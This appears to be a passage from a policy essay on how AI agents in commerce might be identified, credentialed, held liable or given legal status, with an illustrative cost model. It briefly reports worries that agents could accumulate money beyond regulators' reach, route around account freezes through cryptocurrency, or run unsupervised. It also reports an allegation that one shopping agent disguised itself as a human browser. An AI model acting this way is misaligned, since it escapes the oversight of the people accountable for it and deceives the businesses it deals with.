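Too much recognition can let owners shed liability. If a Delaware-style company owes the café $1,200 and has only $500, the café may be unable to collect the other $700 from the owners. Hadfield and colleagues point out that tort, liability and property law can already hold people accountable for their agents without giving the agents any rights. A legislature therefore needs a reason other than accountability to create a new kind of company, such as enabling business that wouldn't happen otherwise.

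Even a credential can mislead people, because it doesn't show what the agent will do next. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a prototype in which agents use credentials from trusted third parties to decide how far to trust each other at the start of a conversation. The prototype worked but had limitations when the language model alone controlled the security steps. In such a system, "verified" may mean only that one model accepted what another sent.

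A weak badge can even leave the wholesaler worse off. Say 2% of orders from strangers go unpaid, and the wholesaler takes a $1,200 deposit on each $4,800 order. Its expected loss per order is 2% of $3,600, or $72. If the badge cuts the unpaid share to 1.8%, but the wholesaler trusts it enough to waive the deposit, the expected loss rises to 1.8% of $4,800, or about $86.

Recognition can also give software powers that nobody can check. Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents could accumulate money faster than regulators can follow, on somebody's instructions or eventually of their own accord. They discuss limiting agents' access to payment systems and freezing the accounts of rogue agents, but note that an agent shut out of banks may turn to cryptocurrency, where there is no identity check and no way to reverse a payment. As a starting point, they suggest that developers train agents to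 refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly asks for it, though this would restrain only the agents of developers who cooperate.

Too little recognition leaves victims without a defendant. Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues expect harder cases, such as an operator who covers their tracks or an AI that has no principal and runs on poorly monitored computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for traceable identity, with credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent can't pass on.

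In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) compare four ways of holding agents accountable: watching them, tracking their reputation, preventing harm, and tracing a harmful act to a specific legal person. They argue that only the last gives an injured party a legal remedy. This slightly overstates the case, because the café could be repaid from a bond without learning who posted it.

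Websites also block useful agents. According to Mozilla's *PACT*, a technical article from the maker of the Firefox browser, websites may want to admit an agent that works for one person and block those that flood a site with requests, but they block both because they can't tell them apart. The appeals court in the Perplexity case raised a similar concern, saying that banning the company's Assistant from Amazon "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

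Excluding agents also gives developers a reason to disguise them. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and then confine them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that complies can view a product but can't log in to its customer's account to buy it. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, alleges that Perplexity labels its agent's activity as Google Chrome's, so that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer." Whether or not this is true, the terms give anyone who builds a shopping agent a motive to do the same.

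A seller that wants agents to identify themselves has to offer them something in return. The wholesaler could give credit only to buyers whose agents carry a credential, and ask everyone else to pay in advance.

### Whether traceable agents mean traceable people

An agent's audit trail also records its owner's activities. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that the traceability auditors need also makes it possible to track a person across services and build a sensitive profile. Somebody whose agent books a clinic appointment, pays a divorce lawyer and orders a book on bankruptcy might not want any single company to be able to connect the three.

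A traceable agent can also reveal a business's secrets. If the café chain's agent asks for espresso-machine prices and delivery dates in a town where the chain has no branch, anyone who can trace the agent learns where the next branch will open. This problem is inherent to public blockchains, where an agent's activity reveals its owner's intentions, holdings and trading strategy (*Toward Web 4.0*, 2026).

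Removing a buyer's name may not keep the buyer anonymous. If each seller sees a different pseudonymous number for the same buyer, two sellers can't match their records by number, but they could still match them by delivery address. AI may make such matching much easier. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) studies whether AI agents can identify a particular person by combining anonymized traces, a risk that earlier privacy tests of agents did not measure directly.

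One reply is to have agents prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to do this on the web, but it is an early draft that has had little security analysis.

1. The operator registers its agent with an "anchor," which checks something about it, for instance that a registered company runs it, and issues an endorsement.
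2. At a new website, the agent proves mathematically that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor. The site doesn't learn which of the anchor's customers it is.
3. The site, or a service working for it, gives the agent a pass for a fixed number of requests. The same endorsement can't get a second pass there until a set period is over.

The site can therefore limit each agent's traffic without knowing whose agent it is. But it gives up blocklists and audits because, as Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge, any control that depends on knowing who misbehaved is incompatible with anonymity. Their scheme would suit the café's price inquiries well. It wouldn't help with the order itself, because the wholesaler can't collect $3,600 from an unnamed member of a group.

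China has built a system that hides the principal's name from businesses but not from the state. A paper by He and colleagues, written before the system's public launch, describes how it works. The launch was due in the third quarter of 2026. Three of the four authors work for organizations that take part in the system, and the paper contains no data on the system's performance.

A person proves their identity once, with a face scan, to a service that the Ministry of Public Security runs. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number for that person but not the name. The center then links the number to the public key of each agent the person registers. A seller sees only proof that a verified person registered the agent. To identify that person, a legal authority must compel the center to hand over the reference number and then compel the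 ministry to match it to a name.

The paper is frank about the weaknesses:

- Nothing in the mathematics stops a state from compelling both bodies improperly. The split only ensures that the demand leaves a record in two places.
- The center can see that several agents share a reference number, so it can build a profile of their owner without knowing the name.
- A straw principal, somebody who lends out a verified identity, can be the wrong person to hold responsible.
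- Helpers that share an agent's key look exactly like the agent.

Registration is voluntary for now, but the pressure to register will grow if more services demand it.

To judge such systems, He and colleagues ask whether a principal has more to fear from companies or from the state. They favor leaving the name with the state if companies are the greater threat, and credentials that people control themselves if the state is. They conclude that nobody should deploy a system like this where courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to say whether China passes that test, and given who they are, they were never likely to, but the question matters most for anyone deciding whether to register there.

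The test also leaves out cost. Two compelled disclosures may be reasonable in a fraud investigation, but few sellers would pursue them to recover an unpaid $3,600.

The objection is a good argument against tracing every agent all the time, but a much weaker one against asking a company for its name before giving it credit. He and colleagues note that an organization's identity is largely public anyway, and a café chain that wants three weeks to pay has little reason to be anonymous to its creditor. A private buyer can often stay anonymous by paying in advance.

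### Whether issuers of credentials can decide who trades

Protecting privacy tends to require an intermediary. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, says that a system for controlling access can be decentralized, anonymous or accountable, but in practice only two of these at once. The open web is decentralized and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back under a new account. Logging in with an account from another service adds accountability but reveals activity to a third party. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs someone to set and enforce rules, and whoever does that can also turn people away.

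Cloudflare is itself a candidate for that role. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* describes the company's plan to build an index of AI agents that it would verify and approve. The website Agent Community objects that new and niche agents will start at a disadvantage if the accepted sign of a good agent depends on one network's registry.

Browsers have already faced a similar dispute. In 2023 Google abandoned Web Environment Integrity, a proposal to have users' devices prove to websites which browser, operating system and hardware they were running. Mozilla argues that if sites had admitted only approved browsers, building a new one would have become virtually impossible. Apple has used a related system since 2022 that depends on the manufacturer keeping control of the device. Mozilla competes with both companies, but its reasoning applies equally to agents.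 If a shop accepted only agents that ran on approved hardware, the procurement-software firm would need a hardware maker's permission to do business with it.

Shops can be gatekeepers too. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed in the Perplexity case with Mozilla and three other organizations, argued that hacking law should not give companies like Amazon "veto power" over how the public uses publicly available information on their sites. It also argued that this power would undermine competition. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

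At the moment, though, the lack of an accepted issuer is a bigger problem for agents than a dominant issuer would be. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. The paper's model for such a body is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates behind secure web connections and became nearly universal. Nobody has the standing or the funding to build the equivalent for agents, so the paper suggests that a standards body could do it with government money.

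Let's Encrypt has little power over who may run a website, because it checks only that an applicant controls a web address. An equally simple issuer for agents could confirm who holds a key, but not whether the holder pays its bills. An issuer that vouched for the café's honesty would be far more useful to the wholesaler, but it would have to judge the café, and it could judge wrongly or favor its own customers. No design removes this trade-off between an issuer's usefulness and its power, though competition between issuers can make a bad judgment less damaging.

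Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify, are based on the idea of competition. In Mozilla's account, almost any website could be an anchor and vouch for users who have something hard to fake in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. Each site would choose a "moderator," often itself, to decide which anchors to trust. The moderator would learn only that one of its trusted anchors had vouched for the visitor. It would then issue a credential with a hidden score that rises with good behavior and falls with abuse.

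rud.is (2026), a blog, calls this another trust oligopoly. Security researchers, web archives, users of the anonymity network Tor and makers of small browsers may have no relationship with any anchor. The blog also predicts that people will harvest tokens in bulk, and that the fix will be the same kind of hardware check that sank Google's proposal.

Mozilla answers the first complaint by saying that visitors without an anchor would fall back on existing methods, such as CAPTCHA puzzles. But it says in the same article that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than humans do, so a site has good reason to drop the fallback once most of its customers have tokens. Mozilla also concedes that a moderator can't easily tell a good new anchor from a bad one, since it never sees which anchor vouched for whom. Sites might then trust only a few familiar anchors. To address this, Mozilla proposes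 combining encrypted reports into a score for each anchor, but many details of the design are still open.

Sources also disagree about how far PACT would help agents. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* says PACT doesn't cover agents that act with no person involved. According to Mozilla, an agent can carry its user's credentials, or its operator can become an anchor and vouch for it. The second route would suit the café's agent if moderators agreed to trust its operator, a small procurement-software firm.

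Cloudflare has proposed a registry format for agents that sign their requests. Anyone can use it to publish a list of agents' keys, and each site decides whose lists to trust. This is better than a single official list, but most shops will probably use whatever list their hosting company turns on by default, so that default could matter more than the open format.

Cloudflare sensibly suggests testing all such systems by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still get access to the web. For commerce, the test could be whether a buyer can still buy after every issuer has refused it a credential. The wholesaler passes if it accepts credentials from several unrelated issuers and lets everyone else buy by paying in advance.

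### A calculation with invented numbers

The right level of recognition depends heavily on the size of the deal. The wholesaler's expected cost per deal is

Cost = k + qV(1 − r) + 0.1bV

where V is the value of the deal and k is the cost of checking the agent. The second term is the expected loss from bad deals, with q the chance that a deal goes bad and r the share of the loss the wholesaler recovers. The third is the profit it loses by refusing honest agents, with b the chance of such a refusal and 0.1 a profit margin of 10%.

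All the inputs below are invented.

| Level | k | q | r | b | $1 data query | $4,800 order | $480,000 contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | 10% | 0% | **$0.02** | $86.40 | $8,640 |
| Credentialed | $0.05 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% | $0.05 | **$14.45** | $1,440 |
| Registered | $15 | 0.2% | 90% | 1% | $15.00 | $20.76 | **$591** |
| Legal entity | $2,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 2% | $2,000.00 | $2,014.40 | $3,440 |

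For the espresso machines, the cost of requiring a credential is 5 cents for the check, $12 in expected losses and $2.40 in lost profit. With these numbers, giving no recognition is the cheapest option for deals below $3.33, requiring a credential is cheapest from there to about $8,300, and requiring registration is cheapest above that.

The result for the espresso machines is fairly close. Registration would be the cheapest choice for them too if it cost less than about $8.70 per deal instead of $15.

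Wrongful refusals matter even more for the large contract. If registration turned away 5% of honest agents instead of 1%, its cost would rise from $591 to $2,511, and a credential would be cheaper. The two cost the same when registration turns away about 2.8% of honest agents. Whoever keeps a register, like the card networks, should therefore publish how many honest agents it turns away.

With these inputs, a legal entity is never the cheapest option, because it costs $1,999.95 more than a credential at every deal size. Spreading the $2,000 over a thousand deals would reduce the difference to $1.95 per deal, but the legal entity would still cost more.

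### What the formula omits

The formula counts only the wholesaler's own costs, but a bad deal can also harm third parties. A bad $1 data query, for example, might give a stalker somebody's address. If each bad query did $500 of harm to a third party, the expected cost of a query would be about $10.02 with no recognition, $2.55 with a credential and $16 with registration. A credential would then be worth requiring even for a $1 deal, but the seller wouldn't require one unless it had to pay for the harm.

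The business that requires the checks may also not be the one paying for them. If the café pays the $15 registration cost, registration is almost free for the wholesaler, which may then require it even for a bag of coffee beans. The formula leaves out the loss of privacy, which also falls on the buyer.

Trade that would happen only with limited liability is also missing, and it is the best argument for a legal entity. An investor might back an agent-run equipment business only if its creditors could not take the investor's house. One $480,000 contract at a 10% margin would earn $48,000, far more than the entity's cost of $3,440. But an ordinary limited company would protect the house just as well. The argument favors an A-corp or Delaware's plan only for business that needs a company with no human manager, and nobody yet knows how much of that business there is.

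The formula also treats each deal separately, so a thief could copy a $4,800 database through 4,800 unchecked queries. The thresholds should apply to a customer's running total, as the wholesaler's credit cap does. This requires recognizing returning customers, so each customer needs at least a pseudonym.

Expected cost also doesn't account for the risk of ruin. With no recognition, the large contract has an expected cost of $8,640, which comes from a 2% chance of losing $432,000. A loss that size could ruin a small wholesaler, so it might reasonably pay for registration even if the formula favored a cheaper option.

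### The proposals and the six questions

The formula can't show what a proposal leaves undecided. The table sets the main proposals against the six questions from the recognition of states.

| Proposal | Is there a lasting unit? | Who controls it? | Can it commit and pay? | Does it record or create a status? | What if recognition is refused? | What happens to past deals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
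| Contract law alone | The agent's user | The user, in law | The user is bound, if found | Neither | The user can order in person | They stand |
| Signed credentials and mandates | The principal | Named principal and operator | Shows authority, not money | Records | Prepay or phone | Earlier orders stand |
| Visa, Mastercard and Ant's framework | The operator, cardholder or business | Whoever the networks validated | No loss rule announced | Records | Another network may accept | Left to contracts |
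| Anonymous credentials | Only a vetted group | Hidden from the site | No debtor to name | Records | CAPTCHA or login | Nobody to pursue |
| Pairwise identifiers | The principal, numbered per seller | The registry can say | Can show authority; no bond | Records | Seller may trade anyway | Principal still owes |
| China's identity layer | A verified person or organization | Hidden from sellers | Debtor traceable; no fund | Records | Some services may refuse | Saved proofs allow tracing |
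| Estonia's November bill | An individual | That individual | No proof of funds | Records | Registration is optional | Individual stays responsible |
| Bonded register | The registered entry | Depends on the entry | Up to the unclaimed bond | Records the agent, creates the fund | Contract without a fund | Bond must outlast them |
| Arbel and colleagues' A-corp | The company | Agents manage, humans own | Up to its assets | Creates | No significant business allowed | Company still owes |
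| Delaware's draft company | The company, while the test lasts | An agent manages, one member owns | Its assets, plus the member's top-up | Creates | No appeal to a court | Advance plan required |
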